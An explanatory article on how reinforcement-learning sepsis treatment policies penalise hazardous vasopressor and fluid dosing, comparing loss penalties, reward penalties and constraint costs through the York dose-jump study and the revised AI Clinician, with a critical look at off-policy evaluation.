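# Penalising hazardous behaviour in reinforcement-learning treatment policies: cost functions and reward functions

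## Rewards, losses and costs in learning a treatment policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the consequences of past decisions which decision to take in each situation. Medical researchers use it to build treatment policies, which are rules that map a patient's recorded state to a recommended treatment, usually a dose. Each decision receives a numerical reward, and training searches for the policy with the largest total reward. Developers mostly base the reward on survival or on measurements of how well the organs are working. Anything they leave out of the reward does not affect the policy, and this can include habits that any intensive-care doctor would avoid.

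Vasopressors such as norepinephrine raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Norepinephrine has a half-life of seconds or minutes, so a change of dose acts almost at once, and doctors adjust it gradually. A sudden increase can cause dangerously high pressure or a disturbed heart rhythm, and a sudden decrease can make the pressure collapse. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020) trained a policy with rewards for survival and improved organ function, but no penalty for changing the dose. They then searched its recommendations for the largest jump available, from no vasopressor to the top dose level or back in a single step. The policy made that jump at least once for 756 of 2,160 test patients (35%), while the doctors who treated those patients made it for 57 (2.6%).

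When the reward does not penalise hazardous behaviour, developers can add a penalty to the error that training minimises, subtract it from the reward, or keep it as a separate quantity with a limit on its total. These choices have different consequences, but they are harder to tell apart because papers use "cost function" for more than one of them.

### The sepsis dosing task

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's abnormal response to an infection. In severe cases, doctors support the circulation with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, but practice varies widely because nobody has established the best combination. Most reinforcement-learning work on sepsis treatment uses MIMIC, an anonymised and openly available database of intensive-care records. Its third version, MIMIC-III, covers 61,532 admissions to a Boston teaching hospital between 2001 and 2012.

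To turn such records into a learning problem, researchers cut each patient's stay into four-hour steps. The state at each step summarises the patient's record using variables such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results and a score of organ failure. The best-known version uses 48 variables. The action is the treatment during that step. Researchers usually sort the fluid volume and the highest vasopressor dose into five levels each, which gives 25 possible actions. The lowest level means no drug, and the other four divide the non-zero doses into quarters. The top vasopressor level begins at about 0.45 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute.

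This set-up simplifies treatment considerably. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), which uses the same task as its running example, notes that the set-up treats fluids and vasopressors as the only treatments under anyone's control, while real patients also receive others. The four-hour step is also a convention. Sun, in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, compared several step lengths and got the best and most stable results overall with steps of one and two hours, under one of two learning set-ups. Four-hour steps can also make a gradual dose increase look like a sudden jump, for example when a doctor carefully raises norepinephrine from nothing to a high dose over three hours.

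The simplest version gives a reward only at the end of the stay, +100 if the patient survives and −100 if the patient dies. Other versions add small rewards during the stay when the organ-failure score improves. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.99, each further step reduces a reward by 1%, so late deaths count nearly as much as early ones, whereas a γ near 0 would favour quick physiological improvement over survival. The return is the discounted sum of rewards over a stay, and the value of a policy is the average return expected if treatment followed it.

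The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return for a patient in state s who receives action a now and is then treated according to the policy. Given correct Q values for the best possible policy, choosing a dose only requires comparing the 25 values for the patient's current state and taking the action with the highest.

The best-known attempt at the task is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They took 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III, clustered the four-hourly snapshots into 750 states, counted how often each action led from one state to another, and solved the resulting model by policy iteration, which alternately evaluates and improves a policy until it stops changing. As a precaution, they discarded transitions that occurred fewer than five times, which kept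 the policy to doses that doctors gave reasonably often. They did not limit how much a dose could change from one step to the next. They built 500 such models, kept the one with the highest lower confidence bound on its estimated value, and tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 hospitals in a separate database. The policy scored 84.5 there on a scale from −100 to +100, and the doctors scored 56.9. It would have put patients on vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% for the doctors.

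The AI Clinician only advises doctors, but its advice can affect the doses they prescribe. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) gave 86 intensive-care doctors patient cases on a computer. Seeing the system's suggestion shifted the doctors' vasopressor prescriptions by an average of 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute. A prospective evaluation of the AI Clinician was under way at the time.

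### The reward and the training loss

Q-learning is the standard way of finding the Q values when nobody has a reliable model of how patients respond. It starts from arbitrary guesses and corrects them one recorded step at a time. Suppose the record shows a patient in state s who received action a, earned reward r and moved on to state s′. The algorithm forms a target from the reward and from its own current guess about what comes next:

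y = r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

and then moves Q(s, a) a little way towards y. Say the current guess for Q(s, a) is 40, the patient is still in intensive care so that r = 0, and the best action in the next state has a guessed value of 70. With γ = 0.99 the target is 69.3. If the algorithm closes a tenth of the gap, the guess rises from 40 to about 42.9. After very many such corrections the information about who lived and who died, which enters only at the last step of each stay, has worked its way back to the first.

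A table of guesses is enough when there are 750 states. When the state is a list of continuous measurements, researchers replace the table with a neural network that takes the measurements as input and outputs 25 Q values. They then need a way to adjust the network's internal parameters, θ, and this is where the training loss comes in:

L(θ) = E[(y − Q(s, a; θ))²]

E is the average over recorded steps. Gradient descent reduces L by making small changes to θ. Jia and colleagues, like many others, use a double version, which works on the same principle but has one network pick the best next action and an older copy of that network supply the action's value.

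The reward is thus part of the problem, while the training loss is part of the fitting procedure. The reward defines what counts as a good outcome, and changing it changes which policy is best. The loss measures how far the network's prediction lies from its target, so the squared error in the example above (29.3², or about 858) does not show whether the patient is doing well. A network can fit its targets about as closely as the data allow and still prescribe dangerous jumps if the reward scores those jumps highly. The AI Clinician has a reward but no neural-network loss, because Komorowski and colleagues obtained its policy by counting transitions and solving the resulting model.

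### Three places for a penalty

Let h(s, a) measure the hazard of an action. For dose jumps, one can set h = 1 when the action goes from no vasopressor to the top level or back, and h = 0 otherwise. The state then has to include the previous dose, because h depends on both the previous dose and the new one.

A loss penalty goes into the fitting procedure:

L(θ) = E[(y − Q(s, a; θ))² + λ · h(s, a_θ)]

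Here a_θ is the action that the network currently ranks highest, and λ is the penalty weight. Jia and colleagues' dose-change term is of this type. The reward and the formula for the target y are unchanged. If large dose changes appear to improve survival in the data, their targets stay high, and the extra term pulls the network away from values that it would otherwise fit. λ weighs hazard against squared prediction error, which has no clinical meaning, so it is hard to see how a doctor could judge whether a given λ is too large or too small.

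A reward penalty changes the problem itself:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · h(s, a)

The new reward enters the target, so the penalty propagates back to earlier decisions in the stay, just as survival does. An early decision that tends to leave the patient needing a jump eight hours later therefore loses value as well. The weight λ can be interpreted in terms of survival. Ignoring discounting, a patient with survival probability p has an expected return of 200p − 100, so one point of return is worth half a percentage point of survival. Suppose that in some state the jump has an action value of 60 and a gradual increase has 58. With λ = 1 the jump's value drops to 59 and the policy still chooses it, but with λ = 5 it drops to 55 and the policy chooses the gradual increase. Choosing λ = 5 therefore treats avoiding one jump as worth 2.5 percentage points of survival, a figure that a clinician can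 at least dispute. The drawback is that the penalised policy will give up some estimated survival to avoid jumps, and will give up too much if the weight is badly chosen.

A constraint cost avoids stating any such exchange rate. It keeps the hazard apart from the reward and limits its total:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

The constraint cost cₜ is the hazard h at step t, and d is the cost limit. Researchers call a decision problem of this form a constrained Markov decision process. Without discounting, d = 0.05 allows an average of one jump per twenty patients. Training can then produce a policy that uses those jumps where they add most to expected survival. Because the limit applies to the average over patients, it does not guarantee that any particular patient's treatment will be free of jumps.

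In general machine learning, "cost function" is an old synonym for the training loss, and Jia and colleagues use it that way when they write that they altered the cost function. In constrained reinforcement learning, the cost function is c, the hazard signal whose total must stay under d. "A safety term in the cost function" can therefore describe two different methods, and the formula shows which one a paper uses. Gradient descent minimises a loss penalty alongside the prediction error, whereas a constraint cost is added up over the stay and compared with a limit.

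### Learning from records, and judging a policy by them

A program cannot learn to treat sepsis by trying doses on patients, because some doses could kill them. The work described here therefore uses offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from decisions that doctors have already made. Researchers cannot test the finished policy on patients either, so they estimate how patients would have fared under it from the records of patients whom doctors treated differently. This is called off-policy evaluation, and nearly every claim that a sepsis policy outperforms clinicians depends on it.

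The most widely used method is weighted importance sampling, which reuses the real patients but gives more weight to those whose treatment resembled what the policy would have recommended. For each step of a patient's stay, it divides the probability that the policy would choose the recorded action by the estimated probability that the doctors would choose it. It multiplies these ratios over the whole stay to get the patient's weight, then takes the weighted average of the returns. The method is still in use. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) applies it to 6,928 patients from MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III.

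The multiplication is a weakness because a policy that always recommends a single action gives zero weight to every patient whose doctor even once did something else. To avoid this, Komorowski and colleagues softened their policy for the evaluation, so that it took its preferred action 99% of the time and shared the remaining 1% among the others. If the share is even, each of the other 24 actions has a probability of about 0.0004. One disagreement between doctor and policy then cuts a patient's weight by a factor of roughly 2,400, compared with agreement on an action that the doctors were equally likely to choose. A 72-hour record contains 18 chances to disagree, so the few patients who happen to match the policy throughout can determine almost the entire estimate.

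The AI Clinician's own figures suggest that the estimated value of its policy is too high. Over 18 steps, discounting at 0.99 reduces the reward for certain survival from 100 to about 84. Hospital mortality in the test database was 16.4%, which gives the doctors a value of about 57, very close to the reported 56.9. By the same calculation, the AI policy's reported value of 84.5 would mean that almost no patients die. The calculation is rough, because discounting reduces the reward less for patients with shorter records, but better dosing of two drugs is unlikely to eliminate deaths from sepsis. An average dominated by a few survivors would produce a similar value. Komorowski and colleagues also varied their model of the doctors' behaviour, which has to be estimated, while holding the AI policy fixed. The policy's lower confidence bound stayed above the doctors' upper bound in 66.4% of these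 trials, so the policy had no clear advantage in the other third.

Researchers gauge the problem with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted patients who would provide as much information as the unequally weighted ones. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of drugs against blood clots in a registry of 129,000 stroke patients, found an effective sample size of only 0.21% of its evaluation patients and therefore ruled out importance sampling. *EHR-MPC* (2026), a sepsis study, keeps the method so that readers can compare its results with earlier work, but warns that the estimates vary widely when the learned policy differs substantially from the doctors' policy. This limits the method's usefulness, because a policy that differs little from current practice can improve little on it.

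The main alternative is fitted Q evaluation, which trains a new Q function on the fixed records to predict the return of the policy under test and takes that prediction as the policy's value. This method has no weights that can collapse, but the function has little data to learn from where the policy recommends something that doctors seldom did in that state. Keeping the evaluation model separate from the one used to learn the policy helps to some degree. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) fits three evaluation models from different random starting points and keeps them separate from the model that helps to choose the doses. Without this separation, the estimated values can be inflated. In the stroke study, values read directly from the Q function that had produced the policy were 5 to 131 times as large as those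 from fitted Q evaluation, over about 450 training runs.

Different estimators can also disagree about which policy is better. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Raghu, Komorowski and Singh scored several blends of a learned policy and the doctors' policy by three methods. Weighted importance sampling scored the best blend at 12.1 and the worst at 7.63, and a method that combines weighting with a fitted model gave similar scores of 12.8 and 7.58. The third method used only the fitted model and scored every blend between 9.33 and 9.36, with the doctors' own policy scoring marginally highest. *Position* (2024), a call for critical reassessment of the field, reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset. Results varied with the evaluation metric and the problem formulation, and policies that chose at random sometimes beat the trained ones.

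No estimator can fully correct for reasons for treatment that are missing from the record. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) observes that the sickest patients receive different treatments for reasons that the data only partly capture. A doctor who sees something alarming at the bedside may raise the vasopressor dose. If the patient then dies, the record links a high dose to a death but omits the sign that prompted it. Komorowski and colleagues excluded patients from whom doctors had withdrawn treatment, because those doctors were no longer aiming at survival. This removes one obvious distortion but leaves subtler ones. Confounding could also explain their finding that mortality was lowest where doctors' doses matched the policy's, since the same pattern would appear if doctors and the policy agreed more often about uncomplicated patients. In the stroke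 study, standard methods produced a small gain that just reached statistical significance, +0.0069 with a 95% interval from +0.0001 to +0.014. Adding an intermediate reward raised the gain to +0.0101. The study attributes such gains to confounding.

If the choice of reward can raise or lower the estimated gain, a policy trained with a reward penalty can be compared with one trained without it only when the same reward scores both. Even then, a survival score does not show whether the penalty reduced the hazardous behaviour. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) argues that fitted Q evaluation cannot detect whether a policy adheres to clinical principles. It instead tests policies by altering a patient's physiology in controlled ways and checking the response against treatment guidelines. Jia and colleagues used a simpler check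 for dose jumps, running the policy over held-out records and counting the jumps it recommended. This count doesn't require an estimate of who would have lived, but it uses patient states from stays that doctors managed, and a policy in actual use would soon face different ones.

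## A loss penalty on abrupt vasopressor changes: the York sepsis study

In a 2020 conference paper, Jia and colleagues, a group centred on the University of York, described how they found the abrupt dose changes and then changed the training. In *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) examined how such a change could reach a patient. They used a hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system could injure someone.

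In the planned hospital workflow, a doctor chooses doses of fluid and vasopressor, then sees the program's recommendation and makes the final decision, and a nurse gives the drugs. Two safety engineers, an intensive-care consultant and two machine-learning engineers examined each of these activities with SHARD, a software version of a technique from the chemical industry. They took each of SHARD's guidewords, such as "omission", "late" and "incorrect", and asked what would happen if the activity went wrong in that way. For vasopressors they found six hazards: no drug, an unnecessary drug, the wrong drug, the wrong dose, a delay, and a sudden change between consecutive doses.

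The York researchers identified 19 possible causes of a sudden change in vasopressor dose, including a kinked line and a nurse's arithmetic error. Five of the causes lie in the model's design and training, and each led to a requirement. R1 concerns the patient features in the state. R2 requires developers to define a reward function that captures the desired clinical outcome, and R3 requires them to define an appropriate cost function "to penalise hazardous behaviours". R4 concerns the settings that developers choose for training, and R5 the selection of patients. All five fall under R0, which requires sudden changes in the recommended dose to be close to clinicians' practice.

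The cost function in R3 is the training loss, not a constraint cost. Jia and colleagues list L(θ) in the R3 column of their table of model changes, and neither paper sets a limit on the total hazard. They had counted the starting model's loss as meeting R3, although it penalised no treatment, and they added the dose-change penalty only after their tests had revealed the jumps. The hazard analysis establishes that training should discourage sudden changes, but it is not itself a reason to put the penalty in the loss, because a penalty in the reward would discourage them too.

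### The loss, term by term

The starting model is a double Q-network from Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. The reward is +15 if the patient survives and −15 if not, with smaller rewards along the way for improvements in the organ-failure score and in lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. Jia and colleagues kept this reward but counted survival at 90 days instead of survival in hospital, because some dying patients choose to go home. They trained on 20,938 patients and minimised the following loss:

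L(θ) = E[(y − Q(s, a; θ))²] + λ₁ · max(|Q(s, a; θ)| − 20, 0) + λ₂ · max(|V| − 0.75, 0)

The squared term is the usual prediction error, with y as the double network's target. The λ₁ term, which Raghu and colleagues introduced, is zero when the Q value is between −20 and +20 and grows in proportion to any excess. The final reward is +15 or −15, so a Q value far outside that range is probably an error. The term keeps the fitting stable but does not depend on whether a treatment is dangerous.

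The λ₂ term is new. V is the vasopressor dose that the network currently ranks highest minus the dose in the previous step, in micrograms per kilogram per minute. The term is zero for changes of up to 0.75 in either direction, and beyond that it rises by λ₂ for each further unit. A function that is flat up to a threshold and then slopes is called a hinge. Neither paper gives the value of λ₂. In her doctoral thesis, *Embracing Machine Learning in Safety Assurance in Healthcare*, Jia (2021) reports that she tuned the training settings by hand on a separate set of patients.

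Such a penalty requires the network to know the previous dose, and the 48 features that Raghu and colleagues list include no vasopressor dose. Two patients could have identical measurements while one receives no vasopressor and the other receives 0.786, the typical dose at the top level. The network would have to recommend the same treatment for both. Recommending the top level would incur a penalty for the untreated patient, and recommending no vasopressor would incur one for the treated patient. The network could avoid both penalties only by recommending the middle levels, whatever either patient needed. Jia and colleagues therefore added a feature for the change in dose relative to the previous step.

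There is also a reason to include past doses that is unrelated to the penalty. Lu, Shahn and colleagues, in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, point out that leaving treatment history out of the state means assuming that past treatment affects the future only through the measurements in the state. They consider this assumption usually false. Vasopressors, for example, can have long-term effects on the heart and blood vessels that the short-term measurements do not show.

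The exact content of the new feature is less clear. Jia and colleagues describe it as the difference between the current and the previous dose. If "current" refers to the step for which the policy is about to choose a dose, the feature reveals part of what the doctors decided and would not be available at the bedside before the decision. If it refers to the last two completed steps, the feature doesn't reveal that decision, but it is zero both for a patient who has stayed on no drug and for one who has stayed on 0.786. The network would then need the dose itself from another feature. Jia and colleagues list "vasopressors received" among their features, but Carey, McInerney and colleagues (2022), who rebuilt the model to test it on patients with pregnancy-related sepsis, write in *Fair Reinforcement Learning for Maternal Sepsis Treatment* that its features do not include the clinicians' doses.

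### Which jumps the penalty covers

Jia and colleagues represent each vasopressor level, which covers a range of doses, by its median dose. The five medians are 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786. A jump from no drug to the top level therefore exceeds the threshold by only 0.036. A jump from the lowest non-zero level to the top is 95% as large, at 0.746, but is not penalised.

The table compares the hinge with two other possible penalties: a yes/no penalty of one unit for any change above 0.75, and the square of the change. All three would still need to be multiplied by a penalty weight.

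| Change in dose | Size | Hinge | Yes/no | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.786 | 0.786 | 0.036 | 1 | 0.618 |
| 0.04 to 0.786 | 0.746 | 0 | 0 | 0.557 |
| 0.135 to 0.786 | 0.651 | 0 | 0 | 0.424 |
| 0.27 to 0.786 | 0.516 | 0 | 0 | 0.266 |
| 0 to 0.27 | 0.270 | 0 | 0 | 0.073 |

With these five doses, only a change between no drug and the top level, in either direction, exceeds 0.75. Every violation is therefore the same size, so a hinge with λ₂ = 100 is equivalent to a yes/no penalty with a weight of 3.6 and loses its usual advantage of penalising worse violations more. The two penalties would differ if V used the exact previous dose. Stopping a dose of 1.0 in one step would then exceed the threshold by 0.25, about seven times the excess from the median dose.

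A policy can easily avoid both threshold penalties by recommending 0.04 for one four-hour step and 0.786 for the next. The squared penalty for this route is 0.558, only slightly less than the 0.618 for jumping directly to 0.786. Climbing through every level reduces it to 0.295, so the squared penalty does favour a gradual increase. However, it also penalises ordinary adjustments, and with a large weight it would discourage the network from starting the drug at all.

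Lowering the hinge threshold to 0.3 would bring the penalty to 0.486 for the direct jump and 0.446 for the jump from 0.04, while leaving an increase from zero to 0.27 unpenalised. But every route to the top level would then be penalised, because the last gap alone is 0.516. The medians also hide much of the actual change in dose. A rise from 0.45 to 1.0 counts as no change because the patient stays in the top level, whereas a rise from 0 to 0.45 counts as 0.786.

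Finer dose levels would reduce these distortions, and a policy that outputs a continuous dose would remove the levels. *Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* proposes such a policy and argues that coarse dose levels cause problems in both learning and evaluating a policy.

### What happened to the jumps

Jia and colleagues trained the policy with the new feature and new loss term, then ran it on the same 2,160 test patients. The number of patients with at least one jump above 0.75 fell from 756 to 170, a reduction of 77.5%.

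| Policy | Patients with a jump above 0.75 | Time on vasopressors | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 60 (3%) | 15% | 7.16 |
| Original | 756 (35%) | 38% | 10.9 |
| Modified | 170 (8%) | 24% | 8.07 |

The 60 patients in the doctors' row come from the 2021 paper, while the 2020 paper has 57. The two counts should agree, because with the median doses the only change above 0.75 is 0.786. The difference is small, though, and on either count the modified policy makes the jump in nearly three times as many patients as the doctors do. Jia and colleagues still judge that the policy meets R0, for which they had set no numerical tolerance.

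Some of the remaining gap arises because the policy prescribes vasopressors more often than doctors do, which gives it more opportunities to start and stop them. Dividing each share of patients with a jump by the corresponding share of time on vasopressors lowers the ratio between the policy and the doctors from about three to just under two. This adjustment is rough, since it divides a share of patients by a share of time. The same adjustment leaves most of the improvement between the two learned policies, because time on vasopressors fell by a little over a third, much less than the number of patients with a jump.

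The count uses the same threshold as the penalty. If the modified policy had learned to pass through 0.04 on its way to 0.786, those patients would have moved into the "small-medium" category, which covers changes from 0 to 0.75. Jia and colleagues also plotted the largest change for each patient and describe the modified policy's recommendations as much smoother, which is some evidence that this did not happen. Counts at several thresholds, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, would have shown whether it did.

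Jia and colleagues estimated the values of the two learned policies in the table by fitting a model of how patients move between states and using it to predict each policy's rewards. For the doctors, they averaged the discounted rewards in the records, so errors in the fitted model affect only the learned policies' estimates. Raghu and colleagues had already cautioned that the estimated value of their own policy depended largely on the accuracy of such a model.

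If the scores are taken at face value, the safer policy loses most of the benefit. The original policy beats the doctors by 3.74 points and the safer one by only 0.91. Moving from certain death to certain survival is worth 30 points, so if the whole 2.83-point gap between the policies came from the final reward, without discounting, it would amount to about nine percentage points of survival, a very large loss in exchange for smoother dosing.

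It is doubtful that gradual dosing really reduces survival. Few doctors made large jumps in dose, so the fitted model has to extrapolate where the original policy most often departs from practice. The original policy's advantage could come largely from errors in that extrapolation. The reward also has no penalty for a jump, so the estimate counts an arrhythmia or a burst of high blood pressure only if it affects the organ-failure score, the lactate or the death rate. The comparison does use the same reward for both policies, because the penalty is in the training loss. But the papers report single estimates without confidence intervals, which cannot show whether gradual dosing reduces survival or removes an illusory gain.

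### Whether the penalty caused the reduction

Jia and colleagues introduced the state feature and the loss term together, so the fall from 756 to 170 is their joint effect. The feature alone could have reduced the jumps. A network given information about past dosing can distinguish patients already on a high dose from untreated ones and learn from the records that doctors seldom move between the two extremes.

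Lu and colleagues provide evidence that a change of this kind matters. They trained a similar network on records from the same database and varied one design choice at a time, with five random restarts for most settings. Including treatment history changed the learned policy, as did changing the length of the time step, the reward, the network used to summarise each patient's past and the random starting values. Their treatment history was the total dose given so far, which differs from the York feature, so the result doesn't show how large the effect would be in the York study.

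There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that the loss term had much influence. V depends on which dose has the highest Q value (the argmax), and a tiny change in the network's parameters rarely changes which dose that is. Suppose that a patient is on no vasopressor and that the network values the top dose at 11.2 and the next best dose at 11.0. The penalty is 0.036λ₂. Gradient descent adjusts each parameter according to how a tiny change in it would affect the loss. Such a change might lower the 11.2 to 11.19, but the top dose would still rank highest and the penalty would still be exactly 0.036λ₂, so the slope is zero. The penalty disappears all at once when the two values cross, but the slope before then does not steer training towards that point. A larger λ₂ increases the loss without changing how training adjusts the network.

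A common remedy is to replace the argmax with a softmax, which gives doses with higher Q values higher probabilities. The penalty is then the average over all doses, weighted by these probabilities. If only the two leading doses count in the example, the softmax gives the top dose a probability of about 55%. The expected penalty is 0.0198λ₂, and it falls smoothly as the top dose's value falls, so training can now act on it. Because the excess is only 0.036, holding the top dose's value just 0.1 below its target would take a large λ₂, about 22.

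Another solution is a continuous-dose policy, whose recommended dose varies smoothly with the network's parameters. Beyond the threshold, the hinge penalty has a constant slope that pushes the policy towards a smaller dose change.

The two York papers give the argmax formula and mention no smooth substitute. Jia and colleagues released their code, which would show whether they used one. If they used the formula as written, the reduction in jumps must come from the new feature, chance differences between training runs, or both.

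Chance differences between training runs could be considerable. Carey and colleagues, two of whom co-authored the York study, trained ten models with the same design and ranked the patient features by how much they affected the recommendations. The rankings varied so much that they judged the method useless for evaluating the model. Jia and colleagues had used a similar ranking as evidence that their modified policy relied on sensible clinical measurements. Carey and colleagues did not report how often their ten models recommended the large dose jump, so it is unknown how much that number varies.

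A fair test would train four versions of the policy several times each: with neither change, with only the feature, with only the loss term, and with both. If the feature alone reduced the count to about 170, the penalty would be unnecessary in its present form. If adding a working penalty reduced the count much further, the case for R3 would be stronger than it is on the existing results.

### Whose previous dose?

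The training records contain the doctors' doses, so the "previous dose" in V is the one the patient received. The loss compares the policy's current recommendation with the dose a doctor gave four hours earlier. In the evaluation, Jia and colleagues describe the hazard as a recommendation that moves from one extreme to the other in the following step. This wording suggests that they compared each recommendation with the policy's own previous one.

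The two comparisons can give opposite results. Suppose a doctor keeps a patient on 0.135 throughout, while the policy recommends nothing in one step and 0.786 in the next. The recommendations differ from the doctor's dose by 0.135 and 0.651, and neither difference incurs a penalty. But they differ from each other by 0.786, which the evaluation counts as a jump. Now suppose the doctor gives no vasopressor and the policy recommends 0.786 at every step. The evaluation counts no jump because the recommendations never change, yet a doctor who accepted any one of them would raise the dose from nothing to the top level at once.

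For a program that only advises, the relevant comparison is between the recommended dose and the dose the patient is now receiving. In the York workflow, the doctor makes the final choice and may reject several recommendations in a row before accepting one. How abrupt the change is then depends on the drug already in the patient's blood, not on what the program suggested four hours earlier. Comparing successive recommendations would make sense only if doctors followed every one.

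### When a gradual change is right

The clinical case for gradual dosing is strong when a patient is fairly stable. Norepinephrine acts quickly, so a doctor can make a small change, watch the blood pressure and adjust again. Jia and colleagues cite a review in which doses above 0.5 count as high and suggest a need for rescue treatment, and doses above 1.0 are rare. A recommendation to go from nothing to 0.786 therefore skips the lower doses that doctors would normally try first to see whether they are enough.

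Jia and colleagues support this mostly with pharmacology and established practice, citing the drug's product information and articles on adjusting vasopressor doses. They also discuss a randomised trial in patients recovering from septic shock who were receiving norepinephrine and vasopressin, another vasopressor. Low blood pressure was more common when doctors reduced the norepinephrine first, and the investigators stopped the trial early because of the difference. That result concerns the order in which doctors withdraw the two drugs, not how quickly they should reduce either one.

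Some patients need a fast increase in vasopressor dose. If blood pressure collapses, the brain, heart and kidneys may receive too little blood, and hours at a low dose could do more harm than a sharp increase. The York hazard analysis lists missing and delayed vasopressors as hazards alongside sudden dose changes, and penalising only one of these can make the others more likely. The modified policy recommended vasopressors 24% of the time instead of 38%, and the published results do not show whether the patients for whom it stopped recommending the drug could do without it.

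V depends only on two doses, so raising the dose from 0 to 0.786 incurs the same penalty, 0.036λ₂, whether the patient is in sudden shock or stable. One could waive the penalty for increases while mean arterial pressure is below 65 mmHg, a common initial target in septic shock. This change would be simple because the state already includes mean arterial pressure.

Four-hour steps would limit how well the waiver worked, however, because Raghu and colleagues average repeated measurements within each step. If a patient's pressure is 75 for most of a step but falls to 45 for twenty minutes, the average is 72.5, and the state doesn't show the emergency. The action is the highest dose in the step, so even a careful increase within one step looks like a jump. Jia writes in her thesis that she chose four hours because vasopressor doses can change in that time and because it allowed a direct comparison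 with the earlier model.

Some of the 57 to 60 jumps among the doctors' patients may therefore be emergencies, and others may be careful increases that the four-hour steps have compressed. So zero jumps would be the wrong target for a policy, and R0 sensibly uses clinicians' practice as the standard. But matching the number of jumps would not be enough if the policy made them in different patients. It would be better to check the blood pressure before each jump and ask an intensive-care doctor whether a fast change was justified.

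Increases and decreases also carry different risks. Besides high blood pressure and a disturbed heart rhythm, Jia and colleagues list raised pressure inside the skull and fluid in the lungs as possible results of a sharp rise. A sharp drop can lead to kidney failure or a heart attack, and a stroke can follow a change in either direction. Because the loss uses the absolute value of V, it charges the same for a rise and a drop of equal size. Separate terms would allow separate judgements:

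λ_up · max(V − k_up, 0) + λ_down · max(−V − k_down, 0)

Here k_up and k_down are the largest increase and decrease that incur no penalty, and the two weights scale the penalties for exceeding these limits. Clinicians could allow a fast increase for a patient in shock and still penalise abrupt withdrawal from a patient who depends on the drug. They would also need an exception for withdrawal, since a patient whose blood pressure has risen too far may need a rapid dose reduction. The published counts combine increases and decreases, so they do not show which the modified policy made less often.

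## A reward penalty on hazardous doses: the revised AI Clinician

The danger of a high vasopressor dose depends partly on the patient's blood pressure, which the York loss term ignored. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) judged each dose against the patient's condition and put the penalty in the reward. Their team combined York safety engineers with the Imperial College London group that had built the AI Clinician. According to the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), Jia had identified that system's lack of fixed rules against obviously dangerous doses as a hazard.

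### The four scenarios

Doctors agree more easily on extreme dosing errors than on the ideal dose. The team's clinicians defined four scenarios in which a patient probably receives far too little or far too much of a drug. Two of the scenarios use central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough guide to how full the circulation is. Pressures in the table are in mmHg.

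| Scenario | Patient | Hazardous treatment | Steps with such a patient | Clinicians' hazardous choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mean arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid per hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| B | Mean arterial pressure above 95 | Top vasopressor level, above 0.65 micrograms/kg/min | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C | Mean arterial pressure 55 or less, central venous pressure 5 or less | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
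| D | Mean arterial pressure 75 or more, central venous pressure 15 or more, over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Top fluid level, above 240 mL per hour | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

The thresholds leave a wide margin. Scenario A begins at a blood pressure of 55, ten points below the usual target of 65, and *Artificial intelligence in health care* notes that a single blood-pressure target for sepsis increasingly looks inappropriate. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that low and high pressure have no clear cut-offs, and they repeated their comparison of clinicians with the original AI Clinician over a range of thresholds. However, a fixed threshold still makes the penalty change abruptly, so that leaving a patient untreated incurs the full penalty at a pressure of 54 but none at 56.

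None of the scenarios takes the previous dose into account. A policy can therefore move a patient with a pressure of 50 from no vasopressor to the top level in one step without a penalty, although this is the jump that the York study tried to prevent. However, the scenarios include both underdosing and overdosing, so a policy can't avoid the penalties by prescribing less.

### How the penalty reaches earlier decisions

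The original AI Clinician received a reward only at the end of a stay. Festor and colleagues subtracted a penalty of λ = 30 points from the reward at every recorded step where the clinicians' treatment matched one of the hazardous scenarios, and trained a new policy by ordinary Q-learning. Training was offline, so information about the penalty came only from steps where clinicians had made a hazardous choice.

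Scenario D shows how such a penalty can change decisions that are not themselves hazardous. Suppose a patient has accumulated 9.8 litres of fluid, and another step at the top fluid level would bring the patient within the scenario. In the next state, continuing at the top level has an action value of 60 and the best alternative has 50. A moderate dose now would lead to a state worth 55. With γ = 0.99 and no penalty, the top level is worth 59.4 now and the moderate dose about 54.5, so the policy chooses the top level. The penalty reduces the later 60 to 30, so the best option in that state becomes the alternative worth 50, and choosing the top level now is worth only 49.5. The policy therefore switches to the moderate dose one step before the scenario applies.

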